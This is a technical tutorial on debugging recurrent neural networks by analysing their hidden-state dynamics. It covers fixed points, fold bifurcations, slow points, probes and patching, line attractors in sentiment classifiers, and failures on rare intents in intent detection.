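# Debugging Recurrent Networks by Analysing Their Hidden States

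## Recurrent networks, hidden states and faulty dynamics

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence by applying the same update at each step. The update combines a new input, such as a word or a sensor reading, with the hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. In a purely recurrent model, all the information the network can use about earlier inputs must pass through the hidden state, so a wrong answer at step 500 may originate in the hidden state at step 20, which users never see. Debugging by hidden states means recording these vectors, working out how they change from step to step, and finding where the changes differ from what the task requires.

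Written out, the network is a pair of equations:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = R(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $F$ is the update with all its trained weights, and $R$ is the readout, which turns the state into an output $y_t$. The readout is often very simple. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) analyses networks whose readout is a single matrix multiplication. Faults usually lie in the update. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) treats the update as a discrete-time dynamical system, so the mathematics used to study pendulums and animal populations (equilibria, stability, tipping points) also applies to trained networks.

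### Gated networks, state-space models and looped models

The simplest recurrent network multiplies the old state by a weight matrix, adds the input and squashes the result. It is hard to train because the training signal shrinks or grows by some factor at each step as it passes back through the network, so over a long sequence it tends to vanish or explode. Ceni and colleagues list gating as one of the two main remedies. The long short-term memory network (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014) compute gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. In a GRU the update is roughly $h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$, where $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state and $z_t$ is the gate. When $z_t$ is near 0, the old state and the training signal both pass through almost unchanged.

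State-space models do not squash the state through a nonlinearity. Their update is linear in the state, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, which lets hardware process a long training sequence in parallel. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023. It uses a selection gate to make the coefficients depend on the current token, and the gate's equations appear with the Mamba cases. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention belongs to the same broad family, but its state is a matrix that maps keys to values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes an update in which each step fades every key dimension at its own rate, looks up what the faded matrix returns for the new key, and adds a correction proportional to the error. If the input stays constant and old content decays, a linear update has exactly one resting state, so a single such layer can lose information but cannot get stuck in the wrong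 one of several resting states.

Looped models are recurrent in depth. Each step is another pass of the same block of layers over the model's internal state, and these passes happen before the model produces the next token. *Parcae* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a prelude reads the input, a recurrent unit repeats, and a coda produces the output. In this arrangement, the number of repeats varies during training so that the model can later run for more or fewer loops. The repeated block is a full non-linear transformer block, so its state may settle, drift, cycle or grow without bound.

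Linear recurrences are the best established of these families in the language models of 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and 69 of the 93 layers in its text backbone are Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention layers to reduce the computation and cache that attention needs. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) finds that recent frontier deployments pair linear layers with either a few full attention layers or sliding-window attention. These mixtures complicate debugging because attention gives the model a second route to earlier tokens, so an error may not have come through the recurrent state.

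Some production models also use looping. Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.4 runs a block of 28 layers twice, according to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*. It is less certain whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops; Raschka (2026) lists this among architecture rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Large language models mostly no longer use LSTMs and GRUs, but these networks are small enough to analyse completely.

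### A memory made of one neuron

The vocabulary of dynamics is easiest to learn on a network with a single number for its state. Take the map

$$x \;\to\; \tanh(2.5x + w)$$

where $x$ is the neuron's state (not, for once, the input) and $w$ collects everything else that reaches the neuron. Ceni and colleagues analyse this map and note that in a larger network $w$ stands for the weighted sum of all the other neurons, plus input and noise. The readout is the sign of $x$. The job is to store one bit.

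With $w = 0$, three states satisfy $x = \tanh(2.5x)$: about −0.986, 0 and +0.986. These are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged for a given input. A state that is fixed under one input may move under another.

The slope of the map at a fixed point determines whether nearby states move towards it or away from it. For this neuron, the slope at a fixed point $x$ is $2.5(1-x^2)$. At ±0.986 the slope is about 0.07, so a state 0.01 away from −0.986 is only 0.0007 away after one step. A fixed point that nearby states move towards is called an attractor. At 0 the slope is 2.5, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.025, then to about 0.06, and the state keeps moving away from 0 until it nears one of the attractors. Every starting state below 0 ends at −0.986, and every one above 0 ends at +0.986. These two sets of starting states are the basins of attraction, and the unstable point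 at 0 is the border between them.

An input must push the state across that border to write a bit. A one-step pulse of $w = 3$ moves the state from −0.986 to about +0.49, and it then climbs to +0.986 without further input. A one-step pulse of $w = 1$ moves the state only from −0.986 to −0.898, so the stored bit doesn't change.

The same slope that pulls the state back strongly and protects the stored bit also makes training hard. At the stored state, a training signal is multiplied by 0.07 for each step it passes back through, so after ten steps it is some three hundred billion times smaller.

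In a network with many neurons, the Jacobian replaces the slope. This matrix describes how a small change in each component of the state changes each component of the next state. If all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is stable; if some are larger and some smaller, it is a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites, the linear approximation near a fixed point of a non-linear network has the right qualitative behaviour, provided no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. The paper adds that this exception has caused little trouble in practice. It still matters, because an eigenvalue has size exactly 1 at the moment a memory breaks.

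### How the memory breaks

Now let $w$ rise and stay up. At $w = 0.8$ the negative attractor has moved to −0.891 and its slope has grown to about 0.51, while the unstable point has moved down from 0 to about −0.593. The two are closing on each other. They meet at $x \approx -0.775$, where the slope is exactly 1, and then both vanish. Ceni and colleagues give the value at which this happens for any self-weight $m$ greater than 1:

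$$w = m\sqrt{\tfrac{m-1}{m}} - \tanh^{-1}\sqrt{\tfrac{m-1}{m}}$$

For $m = 2.5$ this comes to 0.905. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points as some quantity varies. In a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation, which is the kind that occurs here, a stable and an unstable point merge and disappear. Past the bifurcation, the neuron's only attractor is positive, so it can no longer hold a negative bit against a steady input.

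Such a memory does not fail immediately, although one would expect it to. Both runs in the table start from the stored value −0.986, with $w$ held constant.

| Step | State at w = 0.8 | State at w = 1 | Change in last step, w = 1 | Readout at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.986 | −0.986 | | negative |
| 1 | −0.931 | −0.898 | 0.087 | negative |
| 2 | −0.910 | −0.847 | 0.051 | negative |
| 3 | −0.900 | −0.807 | 0.040 | negative |
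| 4 | −0.896 | −0.769 | 0.038 | negative |
| 5 | −0.894 | −0.727 | 0.042 | negative |
| 6 | −0.893 | −0.673 | 0.053 | negative |
| 7 | −0.892 | −0.594 | 0.080 | negative |
| 8 | −0.892 | −0.450 | 0.144 | negative |
| 9 | −0.891 | −0.123 | 0.326 | negative |
| 10 | −0.891 | +0.599 | 0.722 | positive |
| 11 | −0.891 | +0.987 | 0.388 | positive |
| 12 | −0.891 | +0.998 | 0.012 | positive |

The network passes every test that reads a stored bit back within nine steps, but at ten steps or more it fails whenever the bit is negative. This failure of length generalisation is visible in the hidden state but not in the short test's score. Changes in the hidden state die away at $w = 0.8$, while at $w = 1$ they shrink until step four and then grow.

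A slow point, which is a state that the update changes very little, causes the near-standstill around steps three to five. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) measures slowness by the squared distance between a state and its successor, averaged over the components. The text-classifier case covers the numerical search for states where this quantity is small. In the one-neuron memory at $w = 1$, the slowest point is $x \approx -0.813$, where one step changes $x$ by only 0.038. No fixed point exists there, and the slow region is a remnant of the two fixed points that vanished.

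*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a ghost as a slow point that draws in nearby states from every direction except one, along which the state creeps past. It reduces the motion near the ghost to $\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the position along the creeping direction and $r$ measures how far the system is past the fold. The time to pass the ghost scales as $1/\sqrt{r}$. The little neuron fits this rule quite well. At $w = 1$ it is 0.095 past the fold and flips at step ten, and at $w = 0.95$ it is 0.045 past and flips at step fifteen. The rule predicts that the second delay will be 1.45 times as long as the first, and the observed ratio is 1.5. Milder faults therefore need longer tests to expose them, and the delay grows without limit as $w$ falls towards 0.905.

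Whether a slow point is a defect depends on the task. Dinc and colleagues train their model on a timing task in which the output must stay at 0 until a set time and then switch to 1, and the model solves it by passing slowly through such a point. The same trajectory would be a bug in a network meant to hold a memory, so hidden-state analysis has to specify what the state should do.

### Symptom, location and cause

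In the failing memory, the symptom is the positive readout at step ten. The location of the fault is where the computation departs from a healthy run, here the neuron's state, which keeps sliding over the first few steps when it should settle. The cause is whatever has to change for the failure to go away, here a $w$ greater than 0.905.

Restoring $w$ to 0.8 confirms the cause only if it is done early enough. At step six the state is −0.673, still below the border at −0.593, so restoring $w$ then returns the state to −0.891. At step eight the state is −0.450, above the border, and the neuron completes the flip even with $w$ corrected. An engineer who restored $w$ only at step eight might wrongly conclude that it was not the cause.

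The cause of a fault can also lie outside the neuron that shows it. Suppose that a second memory, $y$, has the same self-weight of 2.5 as $x$, and that a single connection of strength 1 runs from $y$ to $x$. When $y$ holds +0.986, it feeds 0.986 into $x$, which is past the fold, and a negative bit in $x$ flips at the eleventh step. When $y$ is negative, $x$ keeps its negative bit, so the fault comes and goes with the content of $y$. Ceni and colleagues use a pair of this kind to show that the stability of one fixed point does not determine how many others exist. The Jacobian at the origin has the same eigenvalues with the connection as without it, yet the unconnected pair has four attractors and the connected pair only two.

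In large models, a fault may produce no obvious symptom. Looped language models often have an exit gate, a small component that assigns a probability to stopping after each pass. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Loop* that early in some training runs, the probability of stopping after the first pass rose to nearly 1. Later passes then received no training signal, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer, without looping. The loss curve looked the same as that of a healthy run, and the collapse was visible only in the exit probabilities.

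To find the cause, they varied the learning-rate schedule and the strength of a penalty, β, that keeps the gate's choices spread out. Without a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, the gate collapsed at both β = 0.15 and β = 0.05. It recovered within about 1,000 steps at 0.15 but had not recovered at 0.05 when that run ended at step 2,267. With warm-up, the run at 0.15 never came near collapse, and the run at 0.05 spent about 500 steps near 0.9 before recovering. The schedules with warm-up also lowered the learning rate later, so the comparison changes two things at once. But in a 100,000-step schedule that decline has barely begun by step 2,000, so warm-up is the much more likely explanation.

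### Projections, probes and patching

A real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of components, too many to read by eye. The usual first step is to project the recorded states onto their top two or three principal components, which are the directions along which the states vary most. The resulting plot can reveal clusters, lines and loops, and indicate where to look for fixed points.

Choosing dimensions by explained variance can also hide the fault. Ceni and colleagues observed that trained networks spend most of their time in a few dimensions but briefly use others to switch between stored states, and they warn against relying on explained variance alone. For example, one direction might hold a bit, at +1 or −1 equally often, while another sits at 0 and jumps to 1 on one step in a hundred to trigger a switch. The second direction would account for under 1 percent of their combined variance,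 so a routine cut-off would discard it, along with evidence of bugs in the switching.

A probe is a small classifier that an investigator trains to read a chosen fact from the hidden state, such as which bit the network stored. A successful probe shows that the fact is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. In the one-neuron memory at $w = 1$, by step ten a run that began negative is at +0.599 and a run that began positive is at +0.998. The readout classifies both as positive, but a probe with its threshold at 0.8 still recovers the original bit without error. By step twelve the two states differ by only about 0.0001, so the slightest noise would defeat any probe. It is useful to distinguish a readout that misreads information the network still has, as at step ten, from a network that has lost the information, as at step twelve. A failed probe is weaker evidence than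 a successful one, because a more flexible classifier might have found what a simple one missed.

Neither method changes anything in the network, so neither can establish a cause. Patching can, because it replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Putting −0.986 back into the failing neuron at step five delays the flip from step ten to step fifteen. This proves that the state carries the error forward. It also shows that the state is not the root of the problem, because the countdown starts again.

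With the coupled memories, patching can trace the failure further back. Replacing $y$'s value of +0.986 with −0.986 from the start of the run lets the negative bit in $x$ survive indefinitely, which shows that the signal from $y$ causes the failure. The patch would be useless as a repair, because the new value destroys a positive bit in $x$ just as the old one destroyed a negative bit, and it overwrites whatever $y$ was storing. The lasting repair is to reduce the connection weight from 1 to 0.8, which limits $y$'s push on $x$ to about 0.79, so both bits hold.

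Patching requires more caution in large networks. A transplanted value may combine with the rest of the state into something the network never produces on its own, and the resulting behaviour is then weak evidence of how the network normally works. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because a second pathway may carry the same information.

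## Text classifiers: finding fixed points and learning what normal looks like

The one-neuron memory's equation can be solved by hand, but a text classifier may have hundreds of neurons, so finding its resting states takes a numerical search. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) described the search that most later work has adopted. Researchers have since applied it to sentiment networks, which judge whether a review is positive and mostly work well, and to networks that sort users' requests by intent, one of which fails on rare requests. It helps to understand the sentiment networks first, because an engineer needs to know how normal hidden states behave to recognise an abnormal one.

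### The search

Attractors are easy to find: hold the input constant and run the network until the state stops moving. This never finds a saddle, because a state near a saddle eventually leaves along an unstable direction. Yet saddles often sit on the border between two basins of attraction, which is where a wrong decision may begin. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation. In the notation of an update with separate steps, the quantity to minimise is

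$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,0) - h \rVert^2$$

Here $F(h,0)$ is the state one step later with no input, so $q$ is half the squared distance the state moves in that step. $q$ is zero at any fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs, record the hidden states it visits, and draw a few hundred or a few thousand of them at random.
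2. From each of these states, let a numerical optimiser adjust $h$ to reduce $q$. The network's weights do not change.
3. Keep the end points where $q$ is below a chosen threshold, and merge duplicates.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, and its eigenvalues.
5. Convert the eigenvalues into memory times.

Starting from visited states keeps the search in the region the network uses. A space with hundreds of dimensions could contain fixed points that no real input approaches.

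The one-neuron memory shows how minimising $q$ can find fixed points that running the network misses. With $w = 0$, a search that starts within about 0.41 of zero converges to the unstable point at 0, and a search that starts further out converges to one of the two attractors, at −0.986 and +0.986. Running the network from the same starting states would reveal only the attractors.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 neurons that they had trained to store three bits. From 600 starting states they found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the saddles took part in switching, they chose one transition and raised the input pulse in small increments from zero to its normal size. As the pulse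 grew, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle, and then it crossed to the new attractor. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them, so surplus fixed points are not in themselves a sign of a fault. (Surplus attractors are more worrying, because a state can get stuck in one.)

### Two choices that affect the result

The threshold in step 3 is a judgement. The optimiser stops where the gradient of $q$ vanishes, and that gradient is

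$$\nabla q = (J - I)^{\top}\,\bigl(F(h,0) - h\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian and $I$ the identity matrix. It vanishes at a fixed point, but it can also vanish where the state still moves, provided that $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The one-neuron memory has such a place when $w$ stays at 1. At its slowest point, $x \approx -0.813$, the slope is exactly 1 and $q$ is about 0.0007. A threshold of 0.001 would keep this point and a threshold of 0.0001 would discard it, although it is what delays the failure.

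Sussillo and Barak themselves call the cutoff for slow points arbitrary. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) list subjective thresholds among the method's main weaknesses. An analyst can also choose which accepted points to study. For example, *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) reports about 1,000 slow points in each period of a memory task and computes stability for the slowest 100. Published thresholds are not directly comparable, because some papers divide the squared distance by 2 and others by the number of neurons. In a network of 256 neurons, the same threshold allows a step about 11 times as long under the second convention.

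Repeating the search with several thresholds is a sensible precaution, and so is comparing the state's speed with the length of the task. A state that moves 0.0001 per step in a constant direction travels less than 0.02 during a 175-word review, which is probably harmless, but it travels one unit in 10,000 steps.

A network can perform a whole computation using slow points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two pulses it received, so it had to remember two numbers. They found only two true fixed points. The network stored the numbers on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, along which the state drifted too slowly to matter during a normal trial.

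They then deliberately damaged this network by adding a little random noise to its recurrent weights, and its output began to drift. The sheet was still in roughly the same place, but $q$ had risen at all of its slow points, and a fixed point had appeared away from it. This is a small debugging exercise with a known cause, in which the drift in the output was accompanied by hidden states that no longer stayed still on the sheet that stored the memory.

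The other choice is to set the input to zero. Sussillo and Barak did this for the two memory tasks, where inputs are brief pulses. They kept the input for a third network, which had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. The fixed points that explained its oscillations existed only while the corresponding input was on. Likewise, a search at $w = 0$ would miss the fault in the one-neuron memory. Someone looking for the cause of a bug should therefore search under the input that triggers it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, accordingly keeps the input in $q$.

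When the input changes at every step, the fixed points move too. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracks this movement in a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. Each step has its own attracting fixed point, and the state trails the moving point by one step. The paper also examines an untrained machine, a control that anyone debugging a network could copy, and finds stable fixed points throughout. The stability therefore comes from the architecture, and finding it in a trained network is not evidence that training went well.

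### From eigenvalues to memory times

Near a fixed point, a displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian is multiplied by the eigenvalue $\lambda$ at each step. After $k$ steps its size is $|\lambda|^k$ times what it was. Setting $|\lambda|^k$ equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

which is the number of steps in which a decaying displacement falls to about 37 percent of its original size. The half-life is $\tau \ln 2$, or about 0.69 times as long. An eigenvalue of 0.99 therefore loses half its content in about 69 steps. In the table, 175 steps stands for a review of 175 words.

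| Size of eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Time to halve or double | Share left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | halves in 6.6 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | halves in 69 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | halves in 693 | 84% |
| 1.01 | 100.5 | doubles in 70 | 570% |

Small differences near 1 have large effects. In the second and last rows, 0.99 and 1.01 have nearly the same time constant because the formula takes an absolute value, but 0.99 describes forgetting and 1.01 describes runaway growth. A plot of time constants should therefore show which side of 1 each eigenvalue lies on.

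### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the search to networks that read a review word by word and then label it positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update gate RNNs (another gated design) and simple ungated networks. The training texts came from 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

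Plots of individual neurons in the LSTM trained on Yelp looked hard to interpret. Projecting the states onto their principal components helped, because two or three components captured about 90 percent of the variance across 1,000 test reviews. The search found about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ for each architecture, and other thresholds gave similar results. The points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout direction. When the team started the network from random test-set states and gave it no further input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

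This arrangement is a line attractor, a line of nearly fixed points along which a network can store a running total. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards the positive end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely move it. At the end of the review, the readout converts the state's position on the line into a label.

The linear approximation makes this precise. Suppose that a word with input vector $x$ arrives $k$ steps before the end of the review. Its contribution to the final state is approximately

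$$\sum_a \lambda_a^{\,k}\; r_a\,\bigl(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\bigr)$$

The matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes how a small change in the input changes the next state, so $J^{\text{inp}} x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that effect falls in mode $a$, the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction in which the mode moves the state, and $\lambda_a^{\,k}$ is the fraction that remains at the end. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words had projections of opposite sign, and neutral words had projections near zero. This mode's right eigenvector, $r_1$, pointed along the line of fixed points.

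The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the formula above, its first word keeps about 84 percent of its effect through the slowest mode and about 17 percent through each of the next two. If a classifier of this type misjudged long reviews, it would be natural to check the time constant of its slowest mode. A value near 100 would mean that the opening words lost most of their effect by the end of the review, and an eigenvalue above 1 would mean that their effect grew with each later word.

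Zero input was a fair choice for these networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the linearisation around the average word vector and got the same results, which is unsurprising because that average differed from zero by less than 0.008. The check takes little effort, and zero input may not be a fair choice for other vocabularies.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a line attractor in nearly all of their combinations of architecture and dataset, although the simple network trained on Yelp also showed an unstable oscillation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports more generally that networks trained on the same task have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents trained networks that sustain memories without fixed-point attractors, and one that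 adds up evidence without following slow points. A sentiment classifier with no line attractor would deserve a closer look, but it might just have learned another solution.

The line also explains only part of what these networks can do. A network that only adds up the pushes of positive and negative words ignores word order, as does a bag-of-words model, which sums a fixed weight for each word. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model scored 88.53 percent and beat all four recurrent networks. On Yelp, it scored 93.37 percent while the GRU scored 95.84 percent, so the GRU must have been doing more than adding up those pushes.

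### Negation, emphasis and a test by removal

The Yelp GRU's advantage over a bag-of-words model depends on word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* tests the GRU on reviews with their words shuffled, which breaks up phrases such as "not bad". Accuracy falls by about 4 percent, to near the bag-of-words level.

An invented language helped to isolate the mechanism. Its words had values from −2 to +2, one special word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to keep the running total developed a line attractor, as expected. The special words pushed the state off the line, into a region where the following word had a different effect. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and for four steps after the reversing word.

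Nobody had specified which words would act like this in the GRU trained on real reviews, so the paper finds them by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes $J^{\text{inp}}$, the network's response to the next input. The words with large effects include "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions account for 96.2 percent of the variation in the states these words produce. Displacements along these directions fade with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

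Neither direction shows up in a plot of the top two principal components, which is the danger Ceni and colleagues warned of. An engineer using that plot to investigate why a classifier misreads "not good" might see only the line.

The decisive experiment removed the mechanism by deleting, at every word, the part of the hidden state that lay in the modifier directions. In example sentences, "not" and "extremely" stopped having any effect, while ordinary positive words still moved the state along the line. Across the test set, accuracy fell by as much as it did when the words were shuffled. Deleting the same number of random directions made a negligible difference. This is good causal evidence because the intervention damaged one ability and spared another, and the random control rules out the possibility that any deletion would do the same.

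Similar tests revealed two smaller effects. The GRU's learned starting state lies far from the line, where it acts like the word "extremely", so the opening words of a review count for more. Removing that part of the starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Final words also count for more, because each word's initial effect takes about 50 steps to fade to its lasting value. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review let it fade and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Effects this small barely show in overall accuracy, but they could matter to someone asking why moving a sentence changed a label.

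Adding the mechanism to a bag-of-words model, through fading modifier effects and special treatment of beginnings and endings, raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 percent and closed about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU. This explanation of the GRU passed a demanding test, because it was enough to rebuild most of the network's advantage in a simpler model.

The simple ungated network departs from this healthy pattern. The words "not" and "extremely" hardly change its response to "awesome" or "awful", and shuffling the words does not hurt its performance. The authors found no clear modifier directions in its hidden states. They suspect that ungated networks are hard to train, but that such a network could in principle carry out the same computation. They did not test this by finding a way to train one that could.

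### Where the linear picture fails

Linear approximations are accurate only near the point where they are made. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, restarting from the true state at every word. The typical error was about 10 percent of the size of the state. When they ran the approximation on its own output instead, the errors accumulated and its trajectory moved away from the LSTM's. The linearised network also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model that they trained directly was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so a linear rule is nearly good enough for the task, and the linearised network's poor accuracy comes from approximating this particular LSTM. In debugging, the eigenvalues are therefore a reasonable guide to how long an input's effect lasts near a given state, but a poor way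 to predict the network's state at the end of a 500-word review.

Even close to a fixed point, eigenvalues describe only the long run. Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.5, so every displacement eventually shrinks, but some grow first. A displacement of size 1 along the second axis grows to size 10 after one step, is still that size after two, and does not fall below 1 until the eighth. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not at right angles, called non-normal matrices, can behave this way. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* finds the same combination in the Continuous Thought Machine, where every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size but some displacements grow at first. A short-lived error can therefore appear in the output even when the fixed point looks perfectly stable.

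*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* tries to improve on a single linear approximation. A list of fixed points does not show which one to use for a given state, so the method trains a second, small network alongside the first. This network takes the current state and proposes a point to linearise around. Training penalises it if the point is not nearly fixed or if the resulting linear system strays from the original network. The linear system can then run through a whole trial without restarting from the true state at each step.

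Joint training can change the network being debugged. On a three-bit memory task, the jointly trained GRU had eight fixed points that were only just stable, a different arrangement from an ordinary GRU's. The same change occurred when joint training started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. But the solution hardly changed on a task in which the network had to add up one of two input streams. Anyone using the method to find a bug would have to check that the bug was still there after joint training.

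Marraffa and colleagues record a trained network's trajectories without changing the network. They then fit a polynomial model to a curved surface that passes through a fixed point and contains the slow part of the motion. Because the surface is curved and the model is nonlinear, the model can include several fixed points and the movement between them, which no single linear approximation can do. They reduced a network of 100 neurons, trained to judge one of two inputs according to context, to one equation in one variable. For a network that generates sine waves, a two-variable model predicted a frequency of 1.92 Hz, and the full network's actual frequency was 1.91 Hz.

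Their results also cast doubt on the idea of a line attractor. A continuous line of exact fixed points is fragile, since a small change in the weights can destroy it. In the context network, they found that without sensory input the supposed line was a slow path leading to one stable fixed point. With sensory input, there were two stable points with an unstable point between them, whose position depended on the input. The sentiment line may well be similar. Most of its 500 "fixed points" could be slow points on a path along which the state drifts towards a few stable ones. This drift would make much less difference over 175 words than over 10,000.

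The reduced models need at least one fixed point whose location is roughly known, and Marraffa and colleagues demonstrate them with inputs that are constant or have small, bounded noise. A text classifier's inputs differ considerably from word to word, so applying the approach to one would take further work.

### Rare requests: a fault in the state or in the readout?

Intent detection means deciding what a user wants, such as to hear a song or book a restaurant. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) compared two datasets. SNIPS contains 14,484 requests to voice assistants, divided almost evenly among seven intents. ATIS contains 5,871 questions about air travel with 26 intents, and almost 74 percent of the questions are about flights.

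On SNIPS, each request traces a path from the starting state to an outer region of the state space, and requests with the same intent end close together. The silhouette score measures this grouping by comparing each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It approaches 1 for a well-separated point and is negative for a point closer to another group. The final states scored between 0.72 and 0.81 across nine network configurations. The readout has one vector for each intent and chooses the intent whose vector has the largest dot product with the final state. These vectors pointed almost directly at the centres of the corresponding groups, with average cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

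The search for fixed points started from more than 25,000 states, and one GRU had only three attractors for its seven intents. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, had already reported that the number of attractors depended on the type and size of the network. A plausible reason is that requests are short and the network answers immediately after the last word, before its state has had time to settle. Having fewer attractors than classes would be a serious defect in a network that had to store its answer, but this one still performed well.

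The network trained on ATIS, a GRU with 64 hidden neurons, has this fault. It reached 93.7 percent accuracy on the 16 intents that appeared in both the training and test data, but a program that always answered "flight" would have scored 71 percent. The F1 score, which combines the share of an intent's requests that the network finds with the share of its guesses of that intent that are right, was 0.97 for flights and 0 for meals.

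To explain such differences, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues split the task into two parts. The update has to bring requests with the same intent into a separate region, and the silhouette score measures this separation. The readout vector then has to point at that region, and cosine similarity measures this alignment.

| Intent | Training requests | Test requests | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
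| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| capacity | 16 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| flight_no | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| distance | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

For "meal", both numbers are poor. Its requests are mixed with those of other intents, so the fault is already present in the state before the readout. The "flight_no" requests, which are questions about flight numbers, do form a distinct group, but the readout vector points well away from it, and the network classifies only two of the eight correctly. This looks like a fault in the readout. Separation is not strictly necessary, however. The "aircraft" requests lie closer on average to another group than to each other, but the network classifies most of them correctly because the readout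 vector points at their centre.

"Quantity" does not fit the scheme, because its F1 is only 0.55 even though separation and alignment are both good. The network found all three quantity requests but also gave that label to about five requests with other intents, whose states land where the quantity readout is highest. The two scores describe how an intent's own requests behave, so they can miss cases where requests with other intents are given its label.

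The numbers for rare intents call for caution because they are based on only a handful of requests. The intent "flight_time" has a single test request. The authors count its separation score of 0.00 as an example of poor separation, but 0.00 is the value assigned by convention to any group of one.

Both scores were also computed after reducing the states to the nine principal components that explain 95 percent of the variance. The six meal requests make up only 0.7 percent of the test set, so this reduction could have discarded a direction that set them apart. Repeating the calculation with all 64 components would show whether it did.

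The comparison also doesn't prove that imbalance is the cause. ATIS differs from SNIPS in its subject and its number of intents, and the authors used a larger network and different training settings for it. Within ATIS, rarity is a poor predictor among the small classes: "capacity" reached 0.86 with 16 training requests, while "distance" reached 0.33 with 20. Some intents may use more distinctive words. Training the same network again on ATIS with the rare intents weighted more heavily would test whether their groups then separate.

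An engineer could test the distinction between state and readout more easily by freezing the update, so that every request produces the same final state as before, and fitting a new readout with equal weight on each intent. If the diagnosis is right, recognition of "flight_no" should improve considerably, but "meal" should improve little because the final states for its requests would still lie among those for other intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not try either repair, so their account of the failures remains a well-specified hypothesis.

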